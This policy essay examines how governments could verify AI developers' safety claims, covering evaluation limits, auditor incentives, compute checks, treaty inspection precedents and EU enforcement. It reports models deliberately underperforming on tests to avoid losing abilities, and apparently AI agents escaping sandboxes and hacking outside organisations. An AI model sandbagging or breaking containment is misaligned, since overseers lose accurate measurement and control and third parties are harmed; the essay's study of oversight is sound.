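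Before August the office had to negotiate for access to models. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, but talks with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the two sides had to settle how to make the access secure (Pisonero Hernández, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The June export order then cut the EU off.

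### What a test result is worth

UK AISI, which runs such tests, wrote in 2024 that evaluations cannot yet serve as "certification" that a system is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, quotes that warning and gives some of the reasons for it. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score substantially, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might do harm.

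The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is a long way from helping a novice make a pathogen. This should help a government that wants to reassure other states, because it would mostly be reporting failures, although a model can fail a test for reasons other than a lack of ability.

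Testers may miss a dangerous ability because they stopped too soon. If a model fails a hacking task in all 100 attempts, they can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 3%. At 3%, a criminal who ran it 1,000 times would succeed about 30 times. Better tools or more time per attempt might raise the rate further.

A model may also deliberately underperform on a test. In *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, gave several models a document warning that if they scored high on arithmetic, their developers would remove that ability. Some, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then deliberately got answers wrong. If a model does this on a hacking test, the testers will record a failure that understates its ability.

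A developer may also supply a different model for testing from the one it sells. To detect this, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using "trusted execution environments", sealed areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. The chip would compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and officials could compare it with the fingerprint of the version on sale. This setup would also hide the weights from the testers and the test questions from the developer, which would help with classified benchmarks. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined state.

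### Who chooses the auditor?

Because there are so few public testers, governments have turned to private ones. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, and the companies that signed the September accord must hire external auditors by the end of this month. The signatories choose their own auditors and presumably pay them. If Illinois developers do the same, as listed companies do with their accountants, the auditor will depend on the firm it is judging for next year's fee.

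An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, measured the effects of that dependence. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who reported their pollution to the regulator. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

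The Gujarat auditors took instrument readings that a second person could repeat the same week. An auditor of an AI developer would have more room for judgment, so leniency would be harder to detect. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes addressing this in stages. Government examiners would do all the work at first, because no healthy market of independent verifiers exists. Later, the government and one accredited verifier chosen by the developer would examine each type of risk. In the final stage, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another.

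ARI also distinguishes between auditing whether a developer follows its own safety framework and auditing whether that framework is good enough, and it would never let a private firm decide the latter. Another state should ask which of the two an audit covered, since a developer can comply fully with a weak framework.

### Checking computing use without seeing the model

Auditors can go through a developer's records, but a rival state would want evidence that the developer could not have made up. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Verifiers have to confirm that the computing a developer declares was what it says, and that there was no large undeclared use. A check on declared training might go like this:

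1. The developer saves copies of the model as it trains, and gives the verifiers a fingerprint of each copy but not the copy itself.
2. The verifiers pick some stretches of the training at random. A data centre that both sides trust re-runs them and compares the results with the fingerprints.
3. Meters on the power supply give an estimate of all the computing the site did, and the declared jobs have to add up to roughly that amount.

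If 5% of the declared stretches were false, re-running 59 chosen at random would expose at least one false one 95% of the time. Sampling works much better here than in the search for three escapes among 10,000 tests, because a developer hiding a large training run has to falsify many entries.

Checking a developer's claims by re-running part of its computation is difficult in practice. Chips do not always give exactly the same result twice, so the verifiers must allow some margin, which a dishonest developer could exploit. The developer might also design data to fool a partial re-run. And someone would have to build a data centre that both the American and Chinese governments trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

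Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checking that could back one another up, and their readiness differs widely:

| Layer | Baker and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|
| **Security features inside AI chips** | Most revealing, but with unsolved problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| **Taps on the network between chips** | Possible to add to existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware |
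| **Sensors, such as power meters** | Possible to add to existing chips; unsolved technical problems |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | "Implementation-ready", with unclear effectiveness |
| **Interviews with staff** | Simple, with precedents; people may lie undetected |
| **National intelligence** | Feasible without the other side's consent, but hard for third parties to verify |

They expect that a state could get around the chip and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart similarly think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that the vast majority of the methods the two reviewed need years of research. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data freely with each other, while their link to the outside would be fast enough to answer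 customers' queries but too slow for training. That would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

To find secret projects, Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than look for hidden buildings, because few companies make the chips and a developer can spread training over many small sites. Governments could also learn of secret projects from staff. If each person on a project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be above 99% for a project with 500 people and 18% for one with 20. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people need to know about a project, so whistleblower programmes may become less effective in a few years. ARI's blueprint would require developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their research, which would at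 least give officials warning of this change.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have relied on each other's certificates for decades, and the Boeing 737 MAX showed how badly that can go. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets authorised Boeing employees approve much of the company's work on the agency's behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to them, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

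The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. Boeing first told the FAA that the software could move the tail's horizontal stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but a safety analysis that went to the FAA still gave the old figure, the Seattle Times reported in 2019. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know how much the software had changed, and they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived those FAA staff.

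The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Regulators in Europe, Canada and China relied largely on the American certificate when they approved it. Faulty sensor readings then triggered the software on two flights, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died.

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash in March 2019. The European Union did so a day later, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The FAA then invited other regulators, including China's, to join a review of how it had certified the aircraft. That October, the panel concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, to assess independently what Boeing proposed. European regulators reviewed the flight controls themselves, sent their own pilots to fly the aircraft, and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the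 FAA, with some conditions of their own. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

Delegation was a reasonable idea. Flying became very safe while manufacturers did much of the checking, and the FAA could never have employed enough engineers to do it all. When Congress reformed certification in December 2020, it kept the system but gave the FAA more say over which company engineers act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems.

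The outdated figure in the safety analysis is the mistake that applies most directly to AI. Developers keep changing models after testing them, so a certificate can be accurate about a version that nobody uses any more. The AI testers are also in a far weaker position than the FAA, which could refuse to let the aircraft fly and had spent decades learning how Boeing worked.

Foreign regulators also had a remedy, because Boeing needed their approval to sell aircraft in their markets. A Chinese ministry that stops believing CAISI can only disregard its assurances, because it cannot summon OpenAI and go through its files.

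### Certifying the regulators

Having outsiders examine the regulator could make such trust less blind. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and colleagues proposed this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organisation would certify states, rather than companies or models, by auditing whether each state's rules and oversight met a common standard. Members would refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and might also stop exporting chips to them.

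Trager and colleagues took the idea partly from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that audits how well governments oversee their airlines and leaves the inspection of airlines to those governments. The United States runs a tougher version. In January 2014 the FAA downgraded India's aviation regulator, which stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to American cities. India hired more inspectors and got its rating back in April 2015, without any airline having to open its files to the Americans.

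An AI version would protect secrets in the same way, since auditors would mostly look at statutes, budgets, staffing and past findings. None of the three Western testing bodies would do well in such an audit today. CAISI and UK AISI cannot compel a developer to show them anything. The AI Office can, but it has perhaps 40 people to cover every systemic-risk model sold in Europe.

The trade penalty is the least plausible part. Few countries could do without American AI, and the current US administration has said that it will not let dialogue move towards global governance. The 737 MAX raises a different objection. The FAA was the regulator that others measured themselves against, and when it certified the plane in 2017 it would surely have passed any audit of its laws and staffing. Such an audit can show that a regulator is able to check a company's claims, but not that it checked the claim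 that mattered. To find that out, auditors would have to redo the regulator's work on a few past cases.

The United States and China could try this on a small scale without creating a new organisation or sharing any secrets. Each side's testers could evaluate the same open model, such as one of DeepSeek's, and compare results and methods. If they disagreed, they would find out why before either government had to rely on the other's word in a crisis.

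### One sentence and the checks behind it

Suppose that in March 2027 the White House wants to tell Beijing: "Our officials tested the company's new model, it cannot break into a protected network without human help, and the company has had no serious incident this year." The White House could justify that statement only if several separate checks succeeded.

| Words in the sentence | Check behind them | What could go wrong |
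|---|---|---|
| **"Our officials tested"** | CAISI's own staff ran the tests | They had too little time, or copied the company's figures |
| **"the company's new model"** | The fingerprint of the tested weights matches the version on sale | The company trained the model further after the test |
| **"cannot break into a protected network"** | Hundreds of attempts, with safeguards off and good tools | A rare success, a better tool next month, or a model that held back |
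| **"has had no serious incident"** | The company's declaration, a search of its logs, private talks with staff | The company missed it, defined it away or hid it |

The last part is the weakest, because the company holds most of the evidence and may not know whether the claim is true. Suppose officials are 95% sure of each of the first three parts and 70% sure of the fourth. If the four are independent, they should be only 60% sure of the whole sentence. Making the first three certain would raise that to 70%, while raising the fourth to 90% would bring it to 77%. A government with a small budget should therefore spend it on logs and whistleblowers before buying more tests.

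Washington could also promise less. The last clause might become "the company has declared no serious incident this year, it faces a fine if that is false, and our officials found none in its January and February test logs". Each part would still be true if an incident came to light in April, so Washington would not have vouched for anything false. Beijing would be less reassured, but it would know what US officials had checked. As of December 2026, no federal official could write even that clause, because the fine exists only in state law and no federal agency has a right to read the logs.

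## Why do some industries accept international transparency and others block it?

A law that let federal officials read AI developers' logs would have to pass Congress, where the developers have lobbyists. When the Chemical Weapons Convention proposed foreign inspectors, American chemical makers helped write the inspection rules and lobbied for the treaty's ratification. American drug and biotechnology firms opposed a protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty banning biological weapons. The US government rejected that protocol in 2001. Yet the main drug and biotechnology associations had supported the chemical treaty (FAS, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*), so they did not object to inspectors on principle.

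### Why chemical makers said yes

After the First World War, some chemical companies that had made poison gas lobbied successfully against American ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam changed the industry's position. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American chemical production capacity, began to support a worldwide ban. Its members no longer made chemical weapons and knew that opposing a ban would look terrible. They also wanted to help shape the treaty rather than have one imposed on them.

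Chemical companies had 14 years to contribute to the Chemical Weapons Convention before governments settled its text. Executives from ten large companies met American officials regularly. At a 1989 conference in Canberra, negotiators met firms representing about 95% of the world's chemical capacity, and an industry group then advised the talks in Geneva. Companies also tried out the inspections, and Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, said that they had put the procedures through "live-fire tests", according to FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*.

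The American chemical industry also had a trade reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention, which makes its members restrict sales of listed chemicals to and from countries that stay outside it. At a Senate hearing in April 1997, William Reinsch of the Commerce Department warned that America's allies would have to apply those controls to American companies if the Senate refused to ratify. The industry put the possible loss at up to $600 million a year, roughly 1% of its exports. It had changed sides in 1978, before there was an agreed text, so the trade penalty can't explain that change, but it was a good argument to take to senators.

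The burden was also light for most firms. Reinsch expected about 2,000 sites to file declarations, more than 90% of them on a three-page form, and expected about 40 inspections a year.

### Why drug makers said no

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. Its members began negotiating one in 1995 (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). PhRMA, the drug makers' association, was willing to accept an investigation of a specific suspicion but opposed routine visits.

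A competitor could have learned more from a biological sample than from a chemical one. An inspector can test a sample from a phosgene plant for nerve agents and learn little else. A sample from a drug company's fermenter may contain the living microbe that makes the drug. The company may have spent years improving that microbe, and a thief could grow more of it from a single vial. Inspectors would also have learned less about weapons from a biological sample, because many lawful laboratories handle dangerous microbes and one making weapons can sterilise its equipment within hours.

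Drug makers had little to gain in reputation either. The public associated them with medicine, and a visit from germ-weapon inspectors could only damage that image. They also risked little by refusing, because the draft threatened no comparable loss of trade. When the United States withdrew its support, its negotiator, Donald Mahley, pointed out that the 1972 ban still bound all 143 member states, according to the U.S. State Department (2001). Drug makers also had less time to shape the text, with six years of talks, while chemical makers had 14 years between backing a ban and seeing the final treaty.

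Negotiators tried to meet their concerns. A joint paper by PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, posted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2016), describes rules that let a host government take whatever steps it thought necessary to protect confidential information. In return, the government had to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions another way.

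Washington had reasons of its own for rejecting the protocol. In a statement on 25 July 2001, Mahley cited the risk to business secrets, but also argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, would endanger national security information and would weaken export controls (U.S. State Department, 2001). Six weeks later, the New York Times reported that American agencies had been secretly running germ-defence projects, one of which had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Declarations under the protocol might have drawn attention to such work.

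Governments in Europe, which has large drug companies of its own, supported the draft protocol, so the industry's interests did not decide every government's position. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argued that the talks would have stalled even without the American withdrawal, because some states had wanted to weaken the convention all along. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the American rejection a huge mistake. Industry opposition probably made the rejection easier without causing it.

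### Which industry do AI developers resemble?

AI developers need to repair their reputation after the summer's break-ins, as chemical makers did after Vietnam. But chemical makers had already stopped making the weapons that the Chemical Weapons Convention banned. AI developers still sell the ability that worries other governments, because a model that helps a bank find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them.

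Developers will probably fight inspection of their model weights much harder than a duty to send notices. Weights are like the drug company's microbe, because anyone who copies them has the product. A rival would learn no more from a figure for total computing power, or from a notice that a model had entered a foreign server, than from a declared range of phosgene production.

No country loses trade today if its developers report nothing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed making access to advanced models and markets depend on compliance. Developers have had early influence over American rules, and executives drafted much of the September accord. But neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly given companies a part in designing the incident channel between them.

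### Why silence can be the safer choice

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to publish their safety incidents. The invented figures below show what each firm gains or loses in a year, in millions of dollars, compared with the case where neither publishes.

| | B discloses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | A +30, B +30 | A −60, B +10 |
| **A stays silent** | A +10, B −60 | A 0, B 0 |

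If both firms disclose, customers trust the whole industry more and both gain. If only A discloses, it looks like the careless one and loses some customers to B. So A should disclose if it expects B to disclose (30 is better than 10) and stay silent if it expects B to stay silent (0 is better than −60).

If A is unsure whether B will disclose, its choice depends on the probability *p* that B will. A can expect 30*p* − 60(1 − *p*) from disclosing and 10*p* from staying silent, so disclosing is better only if *p* is above 75%. Two firms that would each disclose if sure of the other may therefore both stay silent. Disclosure is harder to achieve when it depends on more firms. If A gains only when all four of its rivals disclose, and each is independently 90% likely to, the chance that all four will is 66%.

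If a law fines companies *F* million dollars for hiding an incident, A should disclose when the probability that B will disclose is at least (60 − *F*) ÷ 80. California's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation would lower this threshold from 75% to just under 74%. With a $60 million fine, A should disclose whatever B does. If regulators discovered only one in three hidden incidents, the fine would have to be $180 million to have the same effect. The law also makes A more confident that B will disclose, because B faces the same fine.

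The result depends on how much the silent firm gains from its rival's disclosure. If B gained 40 instead of 10 when A disclosed alone, B would do better to stay silent even if it were sure that A would disclose. Trust between the firms would then not be enough to make B disclose, but a large enough fine would.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a company can benefit from adopting responsible practices before its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. This is plausible for practices that attract people, but an incident report is bad news about the firm that files it, so a recruit is less likely to mention it as the reason for joining.

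### Three plans from three rivals

By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulating the most advanced models. Amodei's plan borrows from the FAA and Altman's from the IAEA. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers FINRA, a private body that American brokerage firms pay for and that polices them under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

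| | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who would test models** | A federal agency, with independent evaluators | CAISI, with certified private assessors | A new body funded by the developers |
| **Could the tester stop a release?** | Yes, from the first day | No | Not at first; later, models would have to pass before sale in the US |

For other states, the details matter more than the resemblance. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint behind the middle column, would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI did not finish testing in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the test would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. OpenAI also proposes compulsory reports of incidents involving "deployed models", which might not cover an internal test like the one that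 led to the Hugging Face breach. It wants democracies to share information through trusted channels, which would leave out China. Amodei has praised the White House's incident hotline with Beijing.

The watchdog Hassabis proposes would start with voluntary reviews up to 30 days before release and have a mostly independent board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cited a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement.

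Critics suspect that the largest companies want rules that smaller ones cannot afford. Axios observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Compliance costs would weigh more heavily on small firms, since $5 million a year is 0.01% of revenue for a firm with $50 billion in revenue and 5% for one with $100 million. The study for Congress found the same imbalance in the chemical treaty's paperwork. Still, the chemical association backed the treaty, even though about a third of its members had sales below $100 million. Lawmakers can limit the problem for AI by exempting small developers from the expensive duties, as the state laws already do, and asking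 all developers for a short incident notice.

### The antitrust suit

Developers also risk being sued if they act together without a law. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which made subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

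The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Four executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily agreed to anything, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that showed only that companies had behaved alike. Amodei had seen the risk and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, but Altman replied that the companies need not wait for one. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption, a kind of lobbying the Court has protected since 1961.

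A government mandate removes most of the antitrust risk of disclosure. If Congress ordered every developer to report incidents within 72 hours, a firm that reported would be obeying the law rather than acting on an agreement with its competitors. If developers also agreed privately on release dates, the mandate would not protect that agreement.

Official encouragement gives much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that federal officials had known of and approved their conduct. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence without authority from Congress. President Trump's praise for the September accord would therefore not protect its signatories if they went further and agreed to delay their models. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act does give companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government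 sponsors and supervises. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

None of this is needed when a company discloses on its own. About a week after the suit, OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped a sandbox again and that it was pausing training for a second time, Fortune reported. OpenAI was already under investigation for the first escape, so it had more to lose by staying silent than most firms would.

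### Will the firms empty the rules?

Anthropic has asked for strict regulation more often than its rivals, which makes its draft federal bill the most awkward evidence against inviting developers to help write the law. Politico published the draft on 16 October, after the company had been showing it to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. The court would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model, but the draft did not mention the harm of leaving it on sale. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including their incident-reporting requirements.

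Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it would revise the leaked draft bill. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei conceded in early December that the clause overriding state laws had been too broad, and wrote that federal rules should mainly set a minimum. He made that concession after a leak and a public outcry, and lawmakers cannot count on every draft leaking.

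The chemical industry, by contrast, supported broad inspections under the chemical weapons treaty. In June 1991 the American industry association and its foreign counterparts asked negotiators to open every plant capable of making chemical weapons to random inspection, not only those that handled the most suspect chemicals. The US government liked the idea at first but narrowed it out of concern for its own sensitive military sites. Some developing countries also wanted less inspection. After ratification, Congress tried to weaken the inspections, according to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* in Issues in Science and Technology.

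The companies had a competitive reason to support wider inspections in 1991. Most of the plants already facing inspection were in Western countries, so wider inspections would cover their competitors too. An AI developer has the same reason to support incident notification rules that also bind Chinese firms, and much less reason to support a power that officials might use against it alone.

Even Anthropic's draft followed this pattern. Hashim thought it was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on models that escape containment, both of which developers understand well, but worse on who approves the evaluators and who can stop a release. Congress could ask developers to draft the procedures, such as how an inspector reads logs without seeing the model's weights, but write the thresholds, fines and blocking powers itself.

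## Can other states get the information without the firm's home government?

Other governments need not wait for Congress to pass a disclosure law, which may take years. A state can require foreign AI developers to provide information as a condition of market access, as the European Union has begun to do. Developers can also report to foreign governments voluntarily, and many have promised to.

### Europe's demands on foreign developers

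The EU AI Act binds any company in the world whose models reach users in the EU. Nagrath (2026) criticises this scope in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*. Most developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps their technical documents and answers the AI Office's questions. The AI Office can therefore question OpenAI or DeepSeek without asking the American or Chinese government for help.

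The threat behind the questions is substantial. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded developers that Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" their models. If a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue made a fifth of its sales in Europe, losing that market would cost it $10 billion a year, far more than the largest possible fine. Few other governments have a market large enough to make a threat of this size. A country that provides 0.5% of the same developer's sales could threaten only $250 million a year, and its own citizens would lose the product if it carried out the threat.

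In its first requests, in late August, the AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what firms do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. Virkkunen would not name the recipients, and said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

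By October the Commission had gone beyond that contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that it was investigating both companies because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). One topic was whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. The Chinese government would presumably want this information too. A developer that gives the AI Office a false or incomplete answer risks a fine.

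The EU also examines some models itself. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September and is testing both, Cornelißen reported.

Incident reports have been less reliable. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach of Hugging Face, but it filed no formal report after independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggested that the company might be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the hijacked German wiki, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI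 had not reported the incident.

The dispute over whether the Act covers unreleased models also affects incident reports. The Next Web noted that the duty to report serious incidents begins when a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI says that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never released. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

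Chinese developers have so far had less contact with European regulators. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot within days. DeepSeek does sometimes make concessions to foreign regulators, and a year later it promised Italy's competition authority clearer warnings that the chatbot's answers might be false. But anyone can download DeepSeek's published weights even after a ban, so Brussels has less leverage over it than over a company that sells access from its own servers.

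### Washington's objections

American officials have mostly objected to Europe's other digital laws. In July, members of Congress urged President Trump to open a trade investigation into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which cover competition and online content (Stanciuc 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Days later, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies with unfair fines and said that the United States would investigate (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). Such an investigation, under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, can lead to tariffs.

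Earlier threats involved AI more directly. In August 2025 Trump said he would impose tariffs and restrict exports of American chips to countries whose digital rules discriminated against American firms. That December his trade representative listed European companies that could face retaliation, including Mistral, France's leading AI developer.

Nagrath, who writes for a Washington think tank, objects to the AI Act itself, arguing that its costs fall disproportionately on American firms and could weaken the United States against China. This is a fair objection to the paperwork, since American companies supply most of the advanced models sold in Europe. It is a weaker objection to questions about containment, because Hugging Face and the German wiki's owners were also harmed when OpenAI's agents escaped.

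Even a trade threat that does not mention AI can make the Commission hesitate to recall an American model. The US government can also withhold a model, as it did with Mythos in June, so European officials cannot assume that a model they want to test will still be available.

### How Washington got to see Chinese audit papers

The United States has used its own stock market to gain access to foreign companies' files. After the Enron fraud, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges, including foreign companies. Chinese firms continued to list in New York, but Beijing refused to let the inspectors see the firms' audit working papers, saying they might contain state secrets.

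American regulators first tried to punish the auditors. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting firms for withholding audit papers. The firms replied that handing over the papers would break Chinese law. In 2015 they settled for $500,000 each, but the inspectors still could not do their work.

Congress then threatened the listed companies. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted that it had invented about $300 million of sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law that December, banned trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years. About 250 Chinese companies, worth roughly $1 trillion, were listed in New York at the start of 2023.

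Chinese regulators signed an agreement with the PCAOB in August 2022, 20 months after the law passed. According to the PCAOB, its main terms were:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which auditors and which audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Inspectors see complete working papers with nothing blacked out, and can keep the information they need. They can view a few items, such as personal data, but not take them away.
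- Inspectors can interview anyone who worked on the audits and take their testimony.

More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. They examined eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and found serious deficiencies in seven. In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had full access for the first time, which removed the immediate threat of a trading ban. A year later it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million because staff had shared answers to training tests.

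The inspectors did not see everything. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. These were among the companies most likely to hold papers Beijing considered sensitive. An AI developer with secret military work might similarly keep a model out of Europe to avoid showing it to officials there.

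The audit dispute is a weak precedent for bypassing a home government, because the inspections began only when Beijing agreed to them. Fining the auditors achieved little while Chinese law forbade them to cooperate. If Washington ordered OpenAI not to answer the AI Office, a European fine would probably fail in the same way. The EU would then have to threaten something the US government valued.

### What developers report voluntarily

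Developers have also promised to disclose information under three international schemes. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks identifying the risks they would find intolerable. Under the Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023, organisations answer a public questionnaire from the OECD, an intergovernmental body. Some governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

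| | Who takes part | What they promise to disclose | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seoul commitments** | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | A public safety framework, with more detail for "trusted actors" | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI |
| **Hiroshima reports** | 20 organisations in the first round, in 2025 | How they assess risks, secure models and handle incidents | Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers |
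| **Paris Call** | Ten companies and six countries | Alerts about serious incidents; outside testing "where appropriate" | Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments |

By late 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a framework. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored those 12 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched its rivals' best practice on every criterion could have scored 52%, which means much of the weakness came from companies doing less than others already did. Most had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or said which model capabilities would make them pause development.

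Companies have also disagreed with outsiders about what they promised. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a full safety report only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied, and nobody was responsible for resolving the dispute.

The Hiroshima reports are longer but harder to compare, because each organisation answers in its own words and the OECD does not check the answers. The OECD's review of the first round, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), found that large technology companies described more advanced testing than smaller organisations did. The questions concern procedures, so a developer can explain how it would handle an incident without mentioning one it has had.

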